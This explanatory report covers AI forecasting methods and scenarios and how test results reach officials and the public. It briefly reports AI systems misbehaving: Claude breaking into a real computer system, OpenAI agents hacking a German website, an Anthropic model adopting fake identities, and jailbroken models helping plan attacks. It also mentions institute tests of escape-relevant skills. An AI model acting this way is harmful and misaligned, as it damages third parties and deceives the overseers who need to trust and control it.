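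A single surprise can't show that 10 percent was the wrong number, but some of the reasons behind the low forecasts now look poor. Several panellists thought that current kinds of AI could not produce the necessary new ideas. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the prize problems. Other panellists were doubtful because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. The 10 percent therefore partly reflects the panellists' views of the award procedure, as well as their views of AI's mathematical ability.

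Wording caused a problem with another of the panel's questions. The institute first reported a 23 percent probability that AI progress by 2030 would match a "rapid" scenario. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the panellists had not been asked for a probability. They had estimated what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description, and someone who expects 23 percent to choose it may think there is almost no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected the report.

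In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a value close to that forecast, 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The same experts gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030. METR's latest estimate is that the 50 percent horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent horizon doubles at the same rate, it would go from Mythos's level to eight hours in about five months.

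### The persuasion tournament

A tournament scores its forecasters, which gives them a reason to be careful and lets everyone see afterwards who was right. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade people who disagreed with them. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

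By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. One concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

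The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters would score 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, while a person who knew nothing and answered 50 percent would score 0.25.

The forecasters also underestimated AI on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these and the Olympiad, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. But both groups overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

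Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended past trends. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Even so, a scout would do well to start from the trend and depart from it only with a reason. Taking the median of many forecasts made them much more accurate, though the medians did not clearly beat the rule either.

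The tournament gives little help in deciding whom to believe about the distant future, because participants who did well on the short-run questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did badly.

### AI 2027 and its grades

A written scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for readers to compare it with what happens. The AI Futures Project published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI does more and more of the company's research and advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It includes figures for revenue, compute and test scores.

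Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, wrote an earlier scenario about the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress on the measurable ones was about 65 percent of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). A simple way to correct the scenario's dates is to divide the time until each event by 0.65. January 2027 was 21 months away when the scenario appeared, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32, so events placed in January 2027 would happen in December 2027.

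The grades for 2025 were uneven:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, reached about $20 billion. The scenario had $18 billion.
- Growth in compute was mostly on pace, although the group could only guess the size of the largest training runs.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best model scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025. The scenario had predicted 85 percent.
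- AI sped up AI research much less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

The group graded its own work, but it does not seem to have been generous. It averaged over categories, and a plain average of the 15 individual predictions would have given a higher score, 75 percent. The grade for time horizons depends heavily on the basis for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the chart it had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the chart, so the lower grade seems fairer to them.

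The group moved its forecasts later during 2025, but moved them earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because of new METR data. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

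A few months later the group raised its grade for *AI 2027* to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace. The two grades aren't fully comparable, because the group had since dropped its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow. It also recorded two clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, and a poll the group used to track public concern about AI showed no rise.

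Dates that move by a year and a half in one quarter are a poor basis for a budget. But ignoring new evidence to keep the dates steady would be worse, and the group at least publishes each change with its reasons. The dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so they don't account for government intervention.

### Accurate and inaccurate forecasts

*AI 2027* is one group's story, so a larger set of forecasts is a useful check. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to forecast the year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

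| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
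| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted most benchmark scores well a year ahead, when they had recent scores to extrapolate from. Their predictions for hacking were worse, partly because some expected companies not to publish high scores. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it.

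The revenue error is the most surprising because the respondents expected a lot from AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it actually grew 4.8-fold. Although the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, Epoch calculates that even with the right one, their assumed growth would have led to at most $19.2 billion.

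So AI enthusiasts can also expect too little, though both this survey and *AI 2027* overestimated how worried Americans would become. Forecasts of AI's effects probably lack good data to extrapolate from, and scouts could improve them by measuring those effects more often.

Few scouts grade their own predictions over many years. The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Such self-grading is more honest than most commentary, but the 48 percent hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed at the time, because a forecaster can raise the rate by predicting only events that already seem likely.

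### Early warning signs

An official may get more use from a sign that a danger is getting close than from a forecast of its date. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to find such signs, which they call canaries after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts list the advances that a harmful capability would require, draw arrows from each advance to those it makes possible, and pick out the ones that many others depend on. Scouts then watch for those advances.

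One example is the use of AI to manipulate voters. Researchers would begin by interviewing people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. Suppose the campaigners say that automated accounts are bad at conversation, and that users leave once they notice they are talking to a machine. The researchers would then bring together specialists in language software and in how people and animals acquire language, and ask them which advances would make the accounts more convincing.

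The specialists might agree that a program has to recognise a person's mood before it can adjust its tone, keep a reluctant user talking or choose a persuasive argument. Mood recognition, which researchers call sentiment analysis, would then have three arrows leading out of it. The specialists would vote on any disagreements. An advance is a canary if many arrows lead out of it or if something important can't happen without it. If sentiment analysis improved sharply, a scout would warn election officials before convincing automated accounts appeared.

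Cremer and Whittlestone offer this as an illustration and did not carry out the interviews. The method needs a delay between the sign and the harm, and they admit that the delay may be short. Large language models strengthen this worry, because developers improved many language skills at once by training bigger models on more text. Someone who watched only sentiment analysis might have had little warning. Developers could also use a map of missing abilities as a list of things to build.

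False alarms are another drawback. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some of them, since watching a harmless advance usually does less harm than missing a dangerous one. This is reasonable if a warning leads only to closer study, but a ban would require much better evidence for the map.

### The OECD and British scenarios for 2030

Governments have also commissioned scenarios, and theirs cover several futures. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 still does tasks that take people hours and needs a lot of help. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI completes many professional tasks that take people a month, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at every kind of thinking task. Hobbs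 and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and think the evidence can't rule any of them out.

Four months later, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which has five scenarios, also without probabilities. The office built its original set in 2023 by giving each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The new set uses six uncertainties, including who controls the best models, how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces.

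The OECD's scenarios vary mainly in what AI can do, while the British ones also vary in factors such as how available AI is and how people use it. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" assume the same modest progress, but in "Open Frontier" freely available models nearly match the best ones, and criminals use them widely. A police minister would learn more from comparing these two than from another scenario that differed only in AI's capability.

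The two sets also differ in their lowest scenarios. In the OECD's, AI plateaus at about its late-2025 level, whereas in the British one it still becomes substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026. The British scenario fits events better so far, because by November 2026 models could finish software tasks that take a person a working week, which is already beyond the OECD's plateau for that kind of work. At METR's latest doubling time, they would be able to finish month-long tasks by mid-2027.

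The UK Government Office for Science's scenarios range from AI that needs regular human help to systems that outperform experts at nearly everything and resist control. A minister could fairly complain that this range rules out almost nothing and that, without probabilities, anyone can pick the scenario that supports their preferred policy. The Office says the scenarios are for testing plans, and that more data or calculation can't remove such deep uncertainty.

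The reply is only partly convincing. Suppose preparing for the most extreme scenario would cost £100 million and prevent £5 billion of damage. The spending is worthwhile if the scenario's probability is above 2 percent. The minister needs some reason to think the probability isn't as low as 0.1 percent, but doesn't need to know whether it is 5 or 30 percent. Scouts can supply a rough figure from polls and tournaments, and should present it with the range of opinion.

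There is still a good case for the wide range, because a narrow one would look more useful but would probably be wrong. A minister in 2022 who planned only for what superforecasters thought likely would have dismissed the Olympiad result, to which they gave about one chance in 43. By considering several futures, officials can look for measures that help in all of them, such as hiring staff who can test AI systems, and identify plans that work in only one. A retraining scheme sized for "Slow Burn", where AI replaces few workers, would be far too small for "Transformation Economy", where it replaces a large share of office staff by 2030. The department could start with a small scheme and agree in advance on what would make it expand.

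An early warning sign could serve as that trigger. One sign Cremer and Whittlestone suggest is flexible memory, which they think would allow AI to keep learning from experience. In the OECD's scenarios, AI remains poor at this even if rapid progress continues, and largely overcomes the weakness only if progress accelerates. So if a system reliably learned a job by doing it, the department would have a reason to expand the scheme before the layoffs began.

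## How findings reach policymakers and the public

Officials can act on a warning sign only if somebody in their department hears of it in time. Test results and forecasts reach officials by several routes, which differ in speed and in how completely they convey the original finding.

| Route | Sender | Receiver | Usual delay | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Officials who test models | Ministers, sometimes the public | Weeks to two years | Names of models, details of dangerous tests |
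| International panels | Scientists from many countries | Governments | Months to a year | The newest results |
| Briefings | Scouts, campaigners, AI developers | Legislators and their staff | Days to months | Detail, doubt and any public record |
| Technical fellows | Specialists on short postings | One office | Hours | The expertise, when the fellow leaves |
| Newsletters and press | Scouts and journalists | Anyone | Hours to a week | How the test worked |
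| AI models | Models trained on other people's text | Whoever asks | Seconds, but with old knowledge | Dates and sources |

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute began testing frontier models in November 2023 and published its first public overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on research on more than 30 systems, in areas such as hacking, chemistry, biology and the skills a model would need to escape human control.

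The public version leaves out a lot. The institute found that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety rules) as the other. But the institute aimed to show general trends, not to compare developers, so a hospital choosing between two suppliers would learn only that safeguards vary. The institute also kept the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, which is sensible but stops outsiders from checking those results.

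The report's summary leaves out more. It says that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. Further on, the institute explains that it measured the length of hacking tasks that models complete half the time, using experts' estimates of how long people would need for them. It adds that eight months is an upper bound, so the real pace may be faster. The summary also says that models now beat PhD-level experts by up to 60 percent on open-ended science questions. The experts scored 38 percent on the biology questions, so a model that beats them by 60 percent scores about 61 percent. A minister who reads only the summary might think the models score close to 100 percent.

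The report is also out of date. It covers models released up to October 2025, and the best of them could complete hour-long software tasks just over 40 percent of the time. Less than a year after the report came out, METR found that models could finish tasks that take a person a working week.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has shown that a government can publish much faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI published an evaluation of it on 1 May. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used tasks that are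 not public.

"Eight months behind" is easy for a legislator to remember, but it leaves out how much the gap varied between tests. V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems on one mathematics test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also rated the models on a common scale, on which every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50 percent chance of solving, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

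A month later, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

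The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is slightly too strong. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in mid-June. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking skills of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In the UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that it was well behind the newest frontier models. The centre still works on methods too. In late November it asked for public comments on draft guidance, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

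These later assessments concern Chinese models, and even for those the public record is incomplete. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that the centre refused to publish its findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. For American models, the administration said in June that it would ask developers to voluntarily submit their most capable ones for cybersecurity tests before release, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised a framework for voluntary testing in August but had not released it by September.

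Under this arrangement, a worrying result can reach a few senior officials before a model goes on sale, sooner than any public report. But a member of Congress or a state governor may never see it, and no outside scout can point out a flaw in the test. Officials have good reason to keep working attack methods secret, but the British report suggests that they could publish combined results without revealing them.

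Mahmood (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, proposed a compromise in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. CAISI would send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, on AI development and international competition to cabinet secretaries, intelligence officials and the leaders of certain congressional committees. A quarterly schedule suits the subject because, at METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 1.8-fold each quarter. Mahmood wants Congress to give CAISI $50 to $100 million a year, partly because it had only 20 to 30 full-time staff. An amendment on the House Rules Committee's website would have a dedicated Pentagon team monitor China's progress in advanced AI and report on it.

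In October 2026 Trump created a more direct route, the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to the president and his chief of staff and plans to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures.

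A single committee could then pass news of an incident from a company to the president. But companies can report only what they notice, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice that Claude had broken into a real computer system in January 2026.

### International panels

Many governments have no testing institute and rely on scientists who review the evidence for all of them. The best-known review is the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. About a hundred experts contribute to it, and some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD send representatives to its advisory panel. A health minister in a small country can therefore get an assessment that no single company or government controls.

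The International AI Safety Report can be out of date by the time it is published. The cutoff for new material in the first edition was 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model two weeks later, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about them before publication in January 2025. The team thought the field was changing too fast for one report a year, so it published two shorter Key Updates before the second edition came out in February 2026. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards.

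The updates reduce the delay, but they cover fewer topics and give the many contributors less time to argue over the wording. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, because even a careful statement about what AI cannot yet do may be wrong by the time a minister reads it.

The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write a yearly summary of the evidence for a meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The summary may inform policy but may not recommend any, so governments have to get advice on how to respond to a finding elsewhere. The panel's chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel has a wider audience than any other scouting body because every member state has a seat there.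 However, a yearly summary is poorly suited to urgent warnings.

Unlike the other two, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office under the AI Act. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its legal powers to investigate.

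The panel can send an alert without waiting for an annual report, and the alert goes to the Commission, which has the power to act but can choose not to. The panel also needs evidence to state its reasons, and developers hold most of that evidence. The Act partly addresses this by letting the panel ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

### Briefings by scouts and campaigners

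Unlike a report, a briefing lets officials ask about the decisions they face. In 2025 Epoch AI briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference on AI, as well as congressional staff in Washington and the British government's AI directorate. Its yearly report lists these meetings but omits what its staff said and what the officials asked.

The fullest account of how legislators respond to briefings comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation of the most powerful AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes meetings that she and her colleagues held with UK politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

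García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The politicians' offices could not make up for this lack of knowledge, because an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Many politicians therefore welcomed a 45-minute meeting where they could ask basic questions. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

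She advises avoiding jargon such as "frontier systems", explaining how AI works before saying how it might go wrong, and bringing recent newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep. When she raises the risk of human extinction, she starts with a 2023 statement on the subject and shows the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it, because politicians have little reason to take a campaigner's word. She also wants politicians to leave with an argument they can repeat, since those who can't explain a position in their own words will be reluctant to take it in public.

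One in three of the politicians publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, which treats AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. García Martínez rightly treats this as better evidence than polite thanks. But she is reporting on her own work, and the politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who never answered. Signing a statement also doesn't show how much a politician understood or remembered. Her figures for staff and prior knowledge are more useful to scouts, because a campaigner gains little by exaggerating them.

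Scouts should be careful with some of the advice. A memorable line helps win support for a fixed position, but the most useful part of a scout's message may be a range of dates or a reason for doubt, which is harder to repeat. The number of meetings is also a limit. Just over a third of 70 is about 25 MPs, or 4 percent of the House of Commons, and reaching them took around half a year. By METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete more than triples in that time, so the first MPs briefed would already need another briefing.

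### Briefings by AI developers

The companies that build AI can tell legislators about a model before anyone outside has tested it. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered models that were good at hacking and what these might mean for critical infrastructure. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI said it had also briefed several other House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House.

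No outside scout could have delivered this news as early. But the staff heard it from companies with a commercial interest in the rules, and the staff could not freely take the claims to an independent expert because the briefings were classified. A company that calls its own model dangerous may be giving an honest warning, but it is also telling potential customers that the model is powerful and legislators that only a well-funded company can handle it safely. An official who has only the briefing can't distinguish these motives.

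A demonstration can move legislators more than a description. In the same month, members of the committee watched people use jailbroken models to get help planning a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called it "very scary", and his colleague Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". The demonstration showed that the safeguards could fail, but it could not by itself show how often they fail or whether the models gave an attacker anything that an ordinary web search would not. A legislator would need to know both to decide how strict a rule should be.

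*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that company briefings fill the gap left by a lack of independent expertise. The companies can afford to provide these briefings. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million, though these figures cover many subjects besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them.

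### Staff, fellows and a new assessment office

Most messages to a legislator pass through an aide, who decides what the legislator will see. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that aides often come to him saying something like "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further instructions. Such an aide may not know whether to read about chatbots for children or about frontier models.

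Fellowships such as Horizon's and TechCongress place technical specialists in the offices of members of Congress. A fellow usually stays for about a year and works like other staff, reading draft bills, preparing questions for hearings and sitting in on meetings with companies. When a company says its model passed a safety test, the fellow can ask who chose the test and whether outsiders repeated it, and can give the legislator an answer the same day.

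But the advice reaches only one office, and much of the expertise leaves with the fellow. Hammond's foundation instead trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. They end up knowing less than a specialist but are more likely to stay. Both kinds of programme rely on private money, and its sources have been controversial.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asks why Congress relies on private programmes for experts when it could hire them itself. One proposal is to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. The office cost $22 million a year at the end, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a new version would cost closer to $100 million. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, already does part of the work, and its technology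 assessment team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

A permanent office can work fairly quickly. Germany's parliament kept its own assessment body, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. Six months is still a long time to wait for a description of what the best models can do. An assessment office would be more useful for questions whose answers last longer, such as what an auditor should examine at an AI company. It could leave the latest capability figures to scouts who update them weekly.

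The Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions in confidence, balances speed and depth by talking to the person who asked. Its director, Karen Donfried, said at a 2026 hearing of the Committee on House Administration that if an office wants a fully referenced memo by an impossible deadline, the service may call the aide, find out what the member most urgently needs to know, and send only that. Scouts could do the same, since an aide whose member votes in two hours may need one figure and its date more than a 50-page report.

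### Newsletters, charts and the press

Publishing is the cheapest way to reach many people at once. In 2025 Epoch AI's website had 987,000 active users, more than four times as many as in 2024, and its newsletter had 10,300 subscribers. Epoch also counted 107 notable mentions in the media and reports. Epoch does not say how many of the users were officials, so these figures show how widely its work spread but not how much it influenced policy.

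Epoch changed its formats to suit busy readers. It published ten times as many newsletter issues as in 2024 and about 30 percent fewer reports and papers. It also produced 38 "data insights", each with one graph and one conclusion. This format makes a finding easier to use in a speech or memo, but people can copy the graph without the method. Epoch's staff also appear on podcasts, where they have time to explain their doubts, though an official can't search an hour of audio as quickly as a page.

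Newsletters are even faster. On 4 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board. Transformer's weekly newsletter covered the story the same day (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The issue also covered OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra the night before and a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that an Anthropic model had taken on "multiple fake identities". The institute's finding got one sentence, which didn't explain how the test worked, and a link to an earlier Transformer article. Readers had to go through that article to find the institute's own account.

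Some findings pass through several outlets and change little. After CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Japanese website Gigazine reported it, and the Korean outlet Digital Today then reported on Gigazine's article. Digital Today's version still included the eight-month gap, the five subject areas and the nine benchmarks. Numbers this simple are easy to repeat accurately, so scouts have good reason to choose carefully which number they put first.

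Public coverage reaches officials through aides who read it and constituents who write in about it. Legislators also treat it as a sign of what voters care about, which is why García Martínez takes newspaper articles to her meetings. Officials can also learn from it what another part of government is doing. After the press reported that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had to stop publishing, Republican senator Ted Budd raised the matter in a letter to two White House officials, citing "reports" as his source (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna's letter in August likewise relied on "public reporting" for the removal of two of the centre's leaders.

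Coverage can also bring a scout's work into official documents. A Federal Reserve paper on AI competition and an International Energy Agency report on energy both drew on Epoch's work in 2025. The KIRA Center, a think tank in Germany, used Epoch's data on AI computing clusters in a report that informed its conversations with senior policymakers.

### AI models as a source of advice

Officials increasingly ask AI their questions directly. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a 2026 survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consulting firm. In the survey, 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with the shares for experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 42 percent were most likely to use it for background research.

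With so many respondents, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about two points, so the rise is probably real, unless Penta reached a different mix of people in 2026. But the question was about topics in general, so the survey doesn't show how many officials ask AI about AI.

People who ask a language model about the state of AI may get an outdated answer. The model learns from text collected up to a certain date. Its developer then spends months training and testing it, and people keep using it for months after its release. Unless the model searches the web, it can describe AI only as it stood when collection ended, and it may present that description as current.

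Suppose an aide asks an AI model how long a task the best AI can complete, and the model's training data ends nine months before the question. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, they have grown almost sixfold in that time. METR's latest estimate is about 40 hours, so the model's answer would be about seven hours. The real error could be larger, because much of the text about AI describes models that were already old when it was written.

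Other facts go out of date in the same way. An aide who asks which American body tests AI models may hear about CAISI and its public reports, but not about its new name or the pause in publishing. A legislator who asks an older model whether AI can hack at an expert level may be told no, although the UK AI Security Institute tested the first model to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025. Such errors matter most when legislators write them into law, for instance by exempting a kind of system they wrongly believe is too weak to cause harm.

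A web search only partly solves the problem, because the model still has to treat its knowledge as possibly out of date and use last month's page over a more famous one from last year. Scouts can help by dating every figure and publishing their data in a form that software can read. Some readers already give scouts' data to AI models. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Epoch AI that he had given OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro files of Epoch's statistics and had it turn them into flashcards.

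Language models can be inaccurate as well as out of date. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that the Congressional Research Service had tried six language models on summarising bills, and none had done it accurately. She did not name the models in that exchange, and newer ones may do better. Her staff could spot the errors because they write such summaries for a living, but an aide who has just been told to "do something on AI" lacks that experience. The aide can at least ask the model for the source and date of each figure, and then open the source.

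## How results are distorted on the way to an audience

An aide who traces a figure about AI to its source will often find a narrower claim than the one people repeat. Usually somebody has dropped a qualification or applied the result to people and tasks outside the study. Sometimes the source never supported the figure at all. These errors need different precautions, since a better chart title can't fix unreliable data.

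### Lost qualifications: METR's time horizon chart

METR's chart shows the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors as obsessed with the chart. It suggests it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

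In the 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist and AI industry critic Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found METR's technical paper mostly careful about its scope. But they said that METR's own blog and tweets left out the paper's warnings, and that other people's posts then applied a result about software to every kind of thinking. One post predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" that take people over an hour, although METR's paper had questioned whether its tasks were representative even of real software engineering.

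By February 2026 the claim had reached local radio. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said METR had found that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. METR's finding was about the length of the tasks AI can complete, which it calls the time horizon. A month earlier, METR (2026) had explained that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated, and people will spend longer on each one. METR also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

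Careful journalists make smaller mistakes of the same kind. The New York Times article pointed out that the chart covers only programming and AI research, and it quoted critics. But it introduced the chart as showing how long AI agents can work before they get stuck, and it described the tasks as ones an agent could complete "reliably". The time horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works, and models usually finish much faster. It also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low to call reliable.

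The 50 percent figure caused a minor panic in May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to the chart at about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes a wave of alarmed posts and a forecaster's worry that Mythos had "broken" the graph because METR had no harder tasks left. Marcus replied that the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure improvement at a higher success rate. He was right, since the model's horizon at 80 percent success was only 3.1 hours.

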